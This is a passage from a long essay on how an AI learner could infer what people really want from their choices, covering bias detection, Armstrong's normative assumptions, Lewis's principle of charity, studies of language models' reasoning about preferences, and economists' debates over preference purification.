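Some biases also distort what people learn from experience, so practice may not correct them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI system can detect this distortion from a user's choices alone. The simulated user chooses among options that either succeed or fail. Each turn, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate, a strategy called *Thompson sampling*.

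A user with a *static* bias perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ therefore appears to succeed at the rate

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, in a world where the options really succeed at the rates ν, has exactly the same experiences and makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 800 choices per user, and the classifiers distinguished the two users no better than chance.

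Whether the confusion matters depends on u and v. Suppose a cigarette helps someone relax on 40% of evenings and a walk on 60%. If they remember every success correctly but half the failures as successes (u = 1, v = 1/2), the apparent rates are 70% and 80%. The walk still looks better, so a helper who mistook this person for their unbiased twin would recommend the right option. At the extreme, if they remember every success as a failure and every failure as a success (u = 0, v = 1), as in the sign-flipped account of the smoker, the rates become 60% and 40%, and the helper would recommend the cigarette.

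The problem arises only because the observer doesn't know how often the options really succeed. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who could also see the real outcomes learned to tell the two users apart. For the person in the example, measuring how well cigarettes and walks relax them would be enough, provided the measurement doesn't rely on their memory.

### Testing for a bias by intervening

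Biechy and colleagues also modelled *confirmation bias*, in which people dismiss failures more readily the more confident they are that an option is good. A user with this bias can get permanently stuck on a poor option, because each failure they dismiss makes them more confident. In one simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 turns. A user stuck like this violates the no-regret assumption even though their choices have settled.

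To detect the bias, the observer makes the user's preferred option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row let the observer tell the two types of user apart almost completely. Another version, which let users choose freely and intervened only when they picked the option being tested, took 27 turns but imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

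The biased user in that comparison was an extreme case. With the settings used, someone who initially estimated the option at 83% would notice about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for considerably milder biases, but it could not reliably separate the two types within 600 turns when the bias was mildest.

Biechy and colleagues proved that static bias is invisible to an observer who only watches, and that intervention reveals confirmation bias. They have not shown that any single bias is both invisible to watching alone and revealed by intervention. Whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question. Forced failures cannot reveal a static bias with v = 0, in which users sometimes overlook successes but never invent them, because biased and unbiased users both see forced failures as failures. Forced failures seem more likely to help when v is above zero, since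 the biased user would still perceive some of them as successes, but Biechy and colleagues do not settle that case.

The test assumes that the user is one of two fully described types. A smoker in a real trial might agree to receive nicotine-free cigarettes on some evenings and keep choosing them. They might be dismissing the evidence that these cigarettes don't relax them, but they might also smoke from habit or enjoy standing outside with a colleague. Biechy and colleagues list habits and changing goals among the explanations their model omits. They would also prohibit fabricated outcomes and allow such tests only with consent and when little is at stake. A smoker who has consented may behave differently because they know about the trial.

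## Normative assumptions that break the tie

Shah and colleagues' learner recovered useful rewards only when they gave it some known rewards or started it from a near-optimal planner, neither of which could have come from behaviour. Armstrong calls this kind of input a *normative assumption*. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he defines it as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy, p(R) = p′(R′).

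### What makes an assumption normative

A person who smokes may be a reluctant smoker who gives in to craving, or a greedy one who simply likes smoking. If a learner starts by giving these two accounts equal probability, they will still be equally probable after it has observed a thousand cigarettes. A learner that adopts the normative assumption that smoking during a craving is poor evidence of liking cigarettes might move the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the reluctant account. Armstrong points out that the learner can apply such an assumption as an extra update after an observation or build it into the prior from the start. The two methods are equivalent, though one may be much easier to compute.

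The assumption that nicotine patches reduce smoking is empirical, because someone can test it by handing out patches and counting cigarettes. Many assumptions are partly empirical and partly normative. Suppose a learner assumes that the smoker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and values a cigarette equally every day. If the smoking rate drifted from 73% to 20% over a month, the learner would have to give up this assumption. But if the rate stays at 73%, counting cigarettes can't confirm that it reflects enjoyment rather than craving, so that part of the assumption is normative.

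Armstrong also holds that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, rather than a way to discover a reward that already existed. On this view they are neither correct nor incorrect, and we can only ask whether we find the resulting definition acceptable. One commenter replied that this presupposes moral anti-realism, and that the rest of the argument works just as well without it. Someone who believes there is a fact about what the smoker wants can call a normative assumption true or false, but still can't find out which by watching the smoker.

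### Why people must share some of these assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. For example, almost everyone thinks anchoring is a bias rather than a preference for paying prices close to random numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

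The argument seems sound, because such agreement would be very unlikely if people were choosing independently among all the compatible pairs. It doesn't show that the shared assumptions are good, or that they are innate, since people could learn them from their parents along with their language. The assumptions are also only partly shared, as Miller's study of American and Indian participants showed.

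In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong describes learning values as "impossible in theory, doable in practice". He argues that researchers can extract the assumptions people already use, so they don't have to work out the right ones from first principles. A commenter asked why this should be any easier than learning people's values directly, since the assumptions are also in people's heads and behaviour alone can't identify them either. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he doesn't think either problem is insoluble. He starts with the assumptions because the same ones would work for everyone, whereas we learn nothing about one person's values by learning another's.

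### Regret, statements and shame

Suppose the smoker says "I wish I hadn't" after every cigarette. On the greedy account, the smoker likes smoking and likes saying those words. A learner that assumes *expressed regret is accurate* can reject that account.

Armstrong describes a similar case in which someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the phone. Without further assumptions, a rational person who says these things could want either gift. If the learner assumes that the stated regret is accurate, the person must want the sword. This still allows the strange possibility that they want the sword, try to hide it, and fail every time.

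Watching the person try to obtain the sword helps to rule this out. If they pursue it competently, they could still be hopeless at lying about it, but that account needs one planner for getting gifts and another for talking about them. A preference for simple explanations becomes useful at this point, because the assumption about regret has already settled whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. Similarly, if the smoker's actions at work and at the shops match what they say they want, the simplest account consistent with the assumption about regret is that they plan competently except when it comes to cigarettes.

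The assumption fails when a formal but beloved relative gives the person a phone and they thank the relative warmly. A commenter pointed out that it also fails for someone who regrets every choice. Armstrong warns that a machine with no other normative assumption might simply minimise regret, for instance by making the smoker stop caring. Trusting regret only in suitable contexts could repair the assumption, but a long list of exceptions would again make it hard to tell complicated biases from values.

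A broader assumption is that *people's considered statements about themselves are true*. This would settle the case of a smoker who never expresses regret but tells a doctor, when asked calmly, that they would rather not smoke. But people lie, and are often wrong about themselves. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong considers training a machine on a database of statements labelled as lies or partial truths. Speakers' labels for their own statements would be no more reliable than the statements, and using labels from other people would mean judging some people's biases by other people's. Someone must also choose which statements count as "considered". If the smoker says in the morning that they want to stop and in the evening that they want a cigarette, counting only the morning statement already assumes that the evening one is the mistake.

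*Emotions such as shame* might mark errors that people don't admit to, as when a smoker claims not to mind smoking but hides the packet from their children. Armstrong suggests looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body, which would help with the polite recipient of the phone. But a person whose family taught them to be ashamed of dancing may blush whenever they dance, and a learner that took the blush as a sign of error would help them give up dancing.

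Armstrong would combine these sources. People would first choose which emotions, and which of the stories they tell about themselves, they think matter. A machine would learn to recognise these and only then interpret what people say. He admits that this still amounts to people answering questions, but suspects that it would be more stable than letting the machine find its own categories. He offers no experiment to support this.

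### Deciding what is irrelevant

Another candidate assumption is that framing effects are not values. Under this assumption, a person who chooses differently in two situations has made a mistake if the situations differ only in ways that don't matter. Time of day and appetite are good reasons for wanting different food, so people don't think it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mostly a theory of which differences shouldn't affect a person's choices.

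Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. The third is the same as the second, except that people know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong ran none of these experiments, though he would bet on the second result. He regards the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as something in between. In all three, an extra event changes the price people offer, and we can tell whether the change reflects a bias or a value only by relying on our view of which events matter to people.

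The assumption therefore settles the case of the random number, but it doesn't help when people disagree about what is relevant. In the Allais paradox, treating the certainty of the million as mere framing means counting a person's aversion to regret as an error. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point about *money pumps*, sequences of trades that drain money from anyone with circular preferences. Philosophers often use them to argue that such preferences are irrational, but a person who enjoyed trading in circles would be paying for entertainment.

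Researchers already rely on this kind of assumption. Many developers train language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences that a bias can obscure, and gives a comparison less weight when a bias seems likely to have affected it. The weighting limits the damage from a biased comparison but doesn't recover the one the person would have made without the bias. It also depends on someone's judgement of which influences count as biases.

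### Alice's poker hand

The learner could also examine the person's internal workings. Armstrong uses an example by Xavier O'Rourke to explain what this adds. Armstrong first presented the example in *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences*, and it appears with different cards in his paper with Mindermann.

In the paper's version, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings and tens. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only a pair of tens beats her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner, or fold. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win, and in this hand those two rewards are exact opposites.

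| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She goes by the cards and expects to win | Calls | Folds |
| She goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to lose it and trusts Bob's manner. Neither account is absurd, unlike the accounts of the anti-greedy and sign-flipped smokers. Asking her may not help, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Armstrong later accepted that we could usually tell from her other behaviour, such as what she tells close friends or what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards. But he added that we would be interpreting that behaviour with our usual assumptions about people. An agent could still want Bob and always act exactly like a woman who wanted money, but it wouldn't be human as we understand humans.

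Suppose we could read the program that makes Alice's decisions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, it calculates

P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂,

where h₁ estimates her chance of winning from the cards, h₂ estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and a sets how much weight the cards get. Let h₁ be 0.99 and h₂ be 0.2. If a = 1 and the program calls whenever P is above 0.5, Alice calls because she expects to win. If a = 0 and the program calls whenever P is *below* 0.5, she calls because she expects to lose. The two programs produce the same action from different goals, so the code contains information that the action does not. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns what a learner can infer from the policy alone.

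However, this reading depends on the labels. We labelled the number that changes with Bob's behaviour as Alice's chance of winning. But Alice may think that Bob looks confident when he is bluffing. Then 0.2 could be her estimate of the chance that Bob has the better hand, and the same code, which calls when the number is below 0.5, would describe a player who is trying to win.

Armstrong proposes looking at how the number changes with experience. If Bob behaves a certain way and then reveals a strong hand, and the number is lower when he behaves that way again, it is plausibly an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. This assumes that a quantity represents whatever it learns to track, and the assumption fails for people who learn badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" for the card "Dolphin", and Alice picks "New York", a coastal city. If her model of how Bob associates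 words gets worse with each round, the learning test implies that she has no such model and may be losing on purpose. Armstrong would still call it a bad model of Bob if it belonged to a larger part of her mind that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him, but this requires a further assumption about what makes something a model.

The same difficulty would arise with a scan of the smoker's brain. A commenter on Armstrong's work observed that people have mental models of other people, including their likes and dislikes. The smoker's brain might contain a strong judgement that smoking is disgusting, but that judgement could belong to the smoker's model of their mother. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could identify such models within ten years. Armstrong conceded in 2018 that neuroscience was mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of his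 proposals.

### A short assumption and a complicated reward

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any sensible account of a person is very complicated. Armstrong argues that an assumption can single out such an account without being as complicated itself.

He imagines a rule that searches an agent's program for two components. The first turns a history of events into a number, and the second takes the first component and a history and returns an action. If the program always chooses its actions by running the second on the first, the rule outputs the first as the reward. Otherwise it outputs a reward of zero. The rule might be short even if the reward it finds is very long, just as "whatever is in the blue notebook" is a short description of a long text.

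The rule works for many programs but not all, since there is no general method for working out what an arbitrary program does. It would return zero on a human brain, because nobody has found a blue notebook there. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that works on people, and he is willing to build facts about human psychology into it, because it doesn't have to work on anything else. The argument doesn't provide such a rule, but it removes one reason for thinking that the rule must be impossibly long.

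### The principle of charity

Philosophers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the charges of his particles, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks which constraints would let us work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts. His interpreter has far more information than a policy provides, since the physical facts include everything a brain scan could show.

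Lewis proposes six constraints, two of which matter most here. The *Principle of Charity* requires us to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want, by our own standards. The *Rationalization Principle* requires the beliefs and desires we give him to provide good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, his action should have the highest expected utility of the actions open to him.

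Charity was already central to the work of Donald Davidson, who wanted to find the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". On Lewis's account, Davidson starts with what Karl says he believes, then works out Karl's beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together, keeping the beliefs as close to ours as possible. Lewis objects that this method relies too heavily on language and makes too little use of Karl's other actions to constrain his beliefs. He prefers to start with all of Karl's behaviour, treating speech as one kind of action, and to work out what Karl's sentences mean afterwards.

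Lewis also has a more generous idea of charity. On this view, we shouldn't credit Karl with beliefs he has had no reason to form, and we should expect him to make the errors we would have made with his evidence. His desires should follow from roughly the same basic values as ours once we allow for his different beliefs, though his upbringing may have changed those values too, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

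The principle of charity rules out the sign-flipped smoker, whose values are the reverse of ours. It works less well for a smoker who knows the risks and is willing to give up some years of life for the pleasure. An interpreter who values health will tend to see this person as a reluctant smoker, especially under the cruder version of the principle. Lewis anticipates the objection that this standard is only our own opinion, and replies by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold.

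For our usual smoker, the two principles conflict. Charity suggests that they want to abstain, as most of us would, while rationalization suggests that they want to smoke, because they do smoke. Lewis expects people to satisfy his principles only "for the most part, more or less", and accepts that when no interpretation satisfies them all, several compromises may be equally good. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires. A compulsive smoker seems no different, so on Lewis's view there may be no single answer to what they want, even if we knew every physical fact about them.

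He denies that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint *perfectly*. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. It also sets him apart from the tradition of W. V. Quine and Davidson. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes that tradition as holding that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

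Lewis and Armstrong both think that the constraints help to define what a desire is, and that people already share them. But Lewis insists that the constraints come from common sense, since adding specialised scientific findings would change the subject. He would presumably object if a rule from neuroscience overruled everything we ordinarily mean by wanting a cigarette. Lewis admits in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had posed the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. That suggests interpreting a smoker partly in the light of what is normal for other people.

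### Do language models already have the assumptions?

Large language models learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise what others do. If the shared assumptions are common sense, these models may already have learned them.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, argue that language models learn which reasons for a choice are plausible. For example, someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and almost certainly doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing various films, or various responses to moral dilemmas, and condense them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth. A learner then inferred each participant's preferences along these dimensions from 20 of their choices. It predicted the participants' other choices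 more accurately than a learner with ten random dimensions, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

Some of this gain comes from the statistical structure of the options, not from knowledge of people's reasons. Ten dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method, with no language model to suggest reasons, predicted choices between films about as well, but did somewhat worse on the dilemmas. In one version of the film experiment, participants could remove inferences they thought were wrong. They preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes, but the corrections did not improve the predictions. Whether the corrected descriptions were better therefore depends on whether we trust what people say about themselves. The study didn't examine whether any of the choices were mistakes.

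*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people more directly. Both saw someone choose among sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, its inferences over 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and up to 0.95 with those of a model that assumes rational choice.

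The agreement therefore seems to rest on a shared assumption that people choose what they want. In a second task, GPT-4o predicted which of two gambles people would take. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were closer to what people do. A learner that made the same assumption about our smoker would conclude that they want to smoke. The participants might not have concluded this, because Evans and colleagues found that people readily mention temptation when a situation suggests it, and a choice between sets of objects doesn't suggest it.

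*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) asked models to infer which restaurant an agent prefers when some may be closed. Its best-developed method takes the model step by step through the Bayesian reasoning from earlier sections. When comparing models with an optimal reasoner, the researchers supplied the possible preferences. This tests whether a model can apply assumptions it is given, more than whether it has the right ones of its own.

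Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) report less favourable evidence in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, have equal value, and that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like more, since 12 is more than 11. GPT-4o nevertheless concluded every time that people prefer Tenits, and both models then leaned towards Tenits themselves. The mistake is more understandable because the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the reader to look for a preference.

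In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih had the models read the abstract of a study that found strong loss aversion and described it as a bias. GPT-4o then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains in its own choices, compared with 1.09 times when it had read nothing. They conclude that models copy behaviour even when a text labels it as biased. But they had told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model that took this literally had little to go on except how people behave. The experiment shows that the label did not stop the copying, but not whether the models would have called the behaviour a mistake if asked.

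*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also studied models' own answers to sixteen questions from psychology experiments. The models tended to answer more like humans on questions about preferences and more rationally on questions about beliefs. For example, on five of the six preference questions, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the typical human response. This pattern could reflect a sense, roughly shared by people, that odd tastes are acceptable and false beliefs are not. It could equally arise because texts contain more correct answers to questions about probability.

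Most of these results come from models that are about two years old, and newer ones may do better. More importantly, none of the experiments showed people and models the same behaviour and asked both which parts were mistakes. An experimenter could do this with Alice's walk past the doughnuts or a smoker's diary. If the answers matched, the model would be a convenient record of the assumptions shared by the people who wrote its training text. Armstrong's objection to the labelled database would still apply, because the learner would be using what some people have written about mistakes to decide which of another person's wants are real.

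## When inconsistency is conflict and not error

Every method so far assumes that a person has one consistent set of wants and that mistakes hide it. This assumption fits the graduate student who underestimated how long a paper would take, but it fits our smoker less well if the smoking comes from a conflict between wants. Behavioural economists face the same difficulty when they advise governments on what is good for people whose choices contradict one another.

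### Preference purification

Many of these economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it rests on a false picture of people.

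Their main example comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, so the director has to decide whether to put the fruit there or the cake. The customers' choices can't settle this, because they follow the display. Thaler and Sunstein appeal instead to what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This appeal has three premises:

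1. Each customer has preferences that don't depend on irrelevant details such as the position of the cake.
2. We can separate these preferences from the errors that distort them.
3. Better reasoning would reveal them.

Infante and colleagues call the supposed owner of such preferences the *inner rational agent*, trapped in a psychological shell. In the terms used earlier, the agent holds the reward function and the shell is the planner. They object that purification works only if people have a capacity that behaves like this agent, even if nobody believes the agent literally exists.

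In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug, and then named a price for selling it back, valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong, or that a correct one exists.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) doubts that people have an overall level of well-being. In his account, a person may be worried about money, pleased by a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but they weigh these feelings against each other only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights can change with the context.

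Hausman defended purification in *On the Econ within* (2016) by questioning whether it lacks a psychological basis. His example is Joe, a customer who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues we can infer that Joe prefers fruit without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) add that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too bound by their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. His regret at the mirror reveals his real preference only if his judgement there has more authority than his judgement in the cafeteria, which is what Hausman needed to show.

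Other defenders define purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. On their definition, a person's purified preferences are those of the most similar hypothetical person whose attitudes are consistent. But several consistent people may be equally similar. For example, we could make the mug valuations agree by lowering the higher one or raising the lower one.

We can sometimes distinguish conflicts from errors. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, and Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that this is a mistake by her own preferences. Infante and colleagues likewise accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have probably made a mistake.

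The effects of attention are harder to classify as conflict or error. To explain why Joe chooses the cake, a psychologist needs to know how the display directs his attention and how his attention affects the weight he gives to taste and health. Calling one way of dividing his attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.

The most developed method of purification, by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, is for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight, resets both distortions to zero, and chooses by what is left. In the Allais paradox, this model explains the usual choices by a function w that converts probabilities into decision weights, with

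w(1.00) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The method treats the difference as an error. But the experimenters tell people the probabilities, and someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance believes the chance is 1%. People choose *as if* they had false beliefs, but that doesn't show that they reasoned from false beliefs.

Hausman rejects this method as question-begging and suggests observing people's choices in situations that present the options without bias, but it isn't clear which situations those are. For some pairs of options, people choose one when offered both but put a higher price on the other when they price each separately, and neither procedure is obviously the biased one.

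Better reasoning might not reveal whether Joe prefers cake or fruit if he takes whichever is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that none of this determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. Then he has no preference between the two, but he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. His choices depend on the display just as Joe's do. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up some of his rankings, and we would learn nothing about Joe from those.

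The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, came to feel that one of his own choices in the Allais paradox was an error. He had made the usual inconsistent choices, then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he chose, so both decisions came down to the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum and reversed one of his original choices to match. Infante and colleagues reply that he had added a third choice to two inconsistent ones and used it to settle the matter because he felt surest of it. They see nothing wrong with doing so, but they see no reason to think it is the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency.

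These arguments show that inconsistency need not be error, but they do not show that it seldom is. Infante and colleagues themselves think a model with a far-sighted self and an automatic self may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The smoker is therefore a better case for purification than Joe is.

Hausman has since conceded that his critics were right about Thaler and Sunstein. He now justifies nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that overeating is usually harmful. Such a rule is enough for arranging food on a counter, because anyone who wants the cake can still reach it. But a learner that relied on it would no longer find out what this particular person values.

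Infante and colleagues offer a more modest use for consistent models, which they call *regularisation*. An economist studying unemployment may give every worker one home address because the model requires it, although some workers have two and some have none. A learner could likewise fit a single reward function to the smoker's behaviour without claiming that the smoker had that function all along.

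### The long-run view

If a person's conflicting preferences have no consistent preference underlying them, a helper needs a rule for deciding which one counts. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge their cinema-goers by a long-run view, which gives the present no extra weight. In the quasi-hyperbolic model this means setting β to 1, which makes our smoker's cigarette a net harm. The rule is appealing because no option gains an advantage merely by being immediate.

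Bernheim objects that the same model allows other readings. Perhaps happiness comes from living in the moment, and people think too much when they plan. He illustrates the general problem with a couple, Norman and Norma, who agree that people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u exceeds some threshold. Norman thinks s measures how eye-catching an option is and u measures how good it is. Norma thinks the reverse. Their daughter thinks s and u both represent preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. All three predict the same choices but disagree about what would make anyone better off.

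An over-strict saver might decide at 30 to turn down every holiday with friends, keep to the plan, and at 70 be financially comfortable but regret missing the holidays. The saver's long-run view at 30 favoured saving, but the view at 70, which is just as free from temptation, favours the holidays. Distance in time weakens the pull of the present, but it can't ensure that people looking back will agree with what they thought when looking ahead. Bernheim mentions the popular wisdom that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office, and wonders whether economists who favour the long-run rule are successful workaholics who want everyone to be like them. The view from the deathbed isn't neutral either, since a dying person no longer has to pay for their retirement.

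Even choices made equally far in advance can differ, depending on how hungry people are when they make them. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

### The preference a person endorses

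The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, or *meta-preferences*. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. By forming the second desire, the addict rejects the craving, which becomes something like an outside force. On this view, a helper should follow the desire the person identifies with, whether or not it concerns the long term.

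Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about desires is still a desire. Adding it to the conflict adds one more competing desire, and being higher-order doesn't give it authority over the others. If it needs the backing of a third desire, the third will need a fourth, and stopping anywhere seems arbitrary. Watson instead distinguished what people *value*, meaning what they judge to be good, from what they merely want.

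Watson's distinction helps with a smoker who sees nothing good in smoking, but not with Joe, whose judgement of what is good changes between standing in the cafeteria and looking in the mirror. One economist suggested that Infante and colleagues ask Joe which context best represents his true self. They replied that his answer would probably depend on the context too.

In Hausman's example, Mary, a borderline diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday morning. On both days she believes she would do better to refuse it. Her judgement doesn't depend on the mirror, so it is stronger evidence than Joe's regret. Hausman still doesn't assume that she is right about herself, because she may be a lover of fine food who is still held back by an ascetic upbringing.

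### The choice made with correct information

Bernheim defers to people's choices except where they misunderstand what their options lead to. He separates *direct* judgements, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from *indirect* judgements, about the means to those outcomes. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. A red box contains apples and a yellow one contains pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one contains bananas. Choosing the yellow box is a mistake, because she would choose differently if she looked inside. Her taste for bananas can't be a mistake in this sense, and Bernheim thinks economics has no objective grounds for telling people they like something too much.

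Bernheim doesn't require a person's preferences to be consistent. If their correctly informed choices conflict, he counts them all, and ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Someone must still certify that the person was correctly informed. With the boxes, anyone can lift the lid to check. But a smoker may know the statistics on lung disease without knowing what it is like to struggle for breath. Bernheim assumes that Norma knows from experience what eating each fruit is like, and nobody can know emphysema that way until it is too late to choose. Hardly any cigarette is an informed choice if the certifier requires that kind of understanding, but most are if statistics are enough. Behaviour can't show which standard is right, so choosing one is a normative assumption. Bernheim accepts the medical consensus that addiction is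 a problem because he thinks neurobiological evidence supports it, but he denies that this evidence justifies overruling other time-inconsistent choices.

A fully informed choice may also be a poor guide to what others should do for the person. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep it all, and who always splits it to avoid guilt. Suppose the whole prize is worth 10 to him, half is worth 5, and guilt subtracts 20. He gets 5 by splitting and −10 by keeping everything. But if someone else imposed the unequal division, he would get the full 10 with no guilt. His choices don't show how much he would enjoy the money in that case, because he would feel guilty even about choosing to let someone else decide.

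Bernheim's later paper deals with this by assuming that people care about the experience of choosing only as far as it affects what they get. He calls this the least problematic route to a usable framework. The assumption is substantial for a machine that makes decisions on people's behalf, because such a machine is meant to relieve them of choosing.

### Four people under three rules

Two more examples, besides the smoker and the saver, make the rules easier to compare. One is the naive gym member, who pays the fee expecting to exercise and then goes home. The other is a parent whose employer keeps offering evening shifts. The parent accepts about half of them, knowing what they pay and what the children will miss.

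| Person | Long-run view | Endorsed preference | Correctly informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain, if addiction disqualifies the evening choice |
| Gym member | Exercise | Exercise, if they identify with the plan | Don't pay the fee; exercise undecided |
| Over-strict saver | Save | Save at 30, spend at 70 | Depends on whether foreseeing the regret counts as information |
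| Torn parent | Undecided | Both | Both |

The rules give the same answer for the smoker if we accept Bernheim's exception for addiction, so a helper could act without deciding which rule is right.

Which of the gym member's choices was a mistake depends on the rule. Under the long-run rule it was going home, because the full plan was worthwhile from the start, while under Bernheim's rule it was paying the fee, because the member misjudged what the membership would lead to. Correcting that forecast turns the naive member into a sophisticated one, who saves the money and still doesn't exercise. This leaves open whether exercising would be better, because the member favours it beforehand and rejects it at the door, and understands it equally well both times.

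None of the rules helps the parent, who has made no error to correct. Planning months ahead doesn't make the children or the money matter less, and the parent endorses both concerns. A Boltzmann learner would infer from an even split that the two options have equal value, and that the parent doesn't care which one they choose each evening. But an indifferent person would choose work if the pay rose slightly, while the parent might be just as torn as before. Like SuperReasoner, the parent may also follow a passing cue, such as a photograph on the desk, without reasoning badly.

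### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when a learner mistakes an inner conflict for a single preference. Their learner is an online platform that aims to make its users happy and measures their happiness by the time they spend on it. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, which would have been right for salad, but the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

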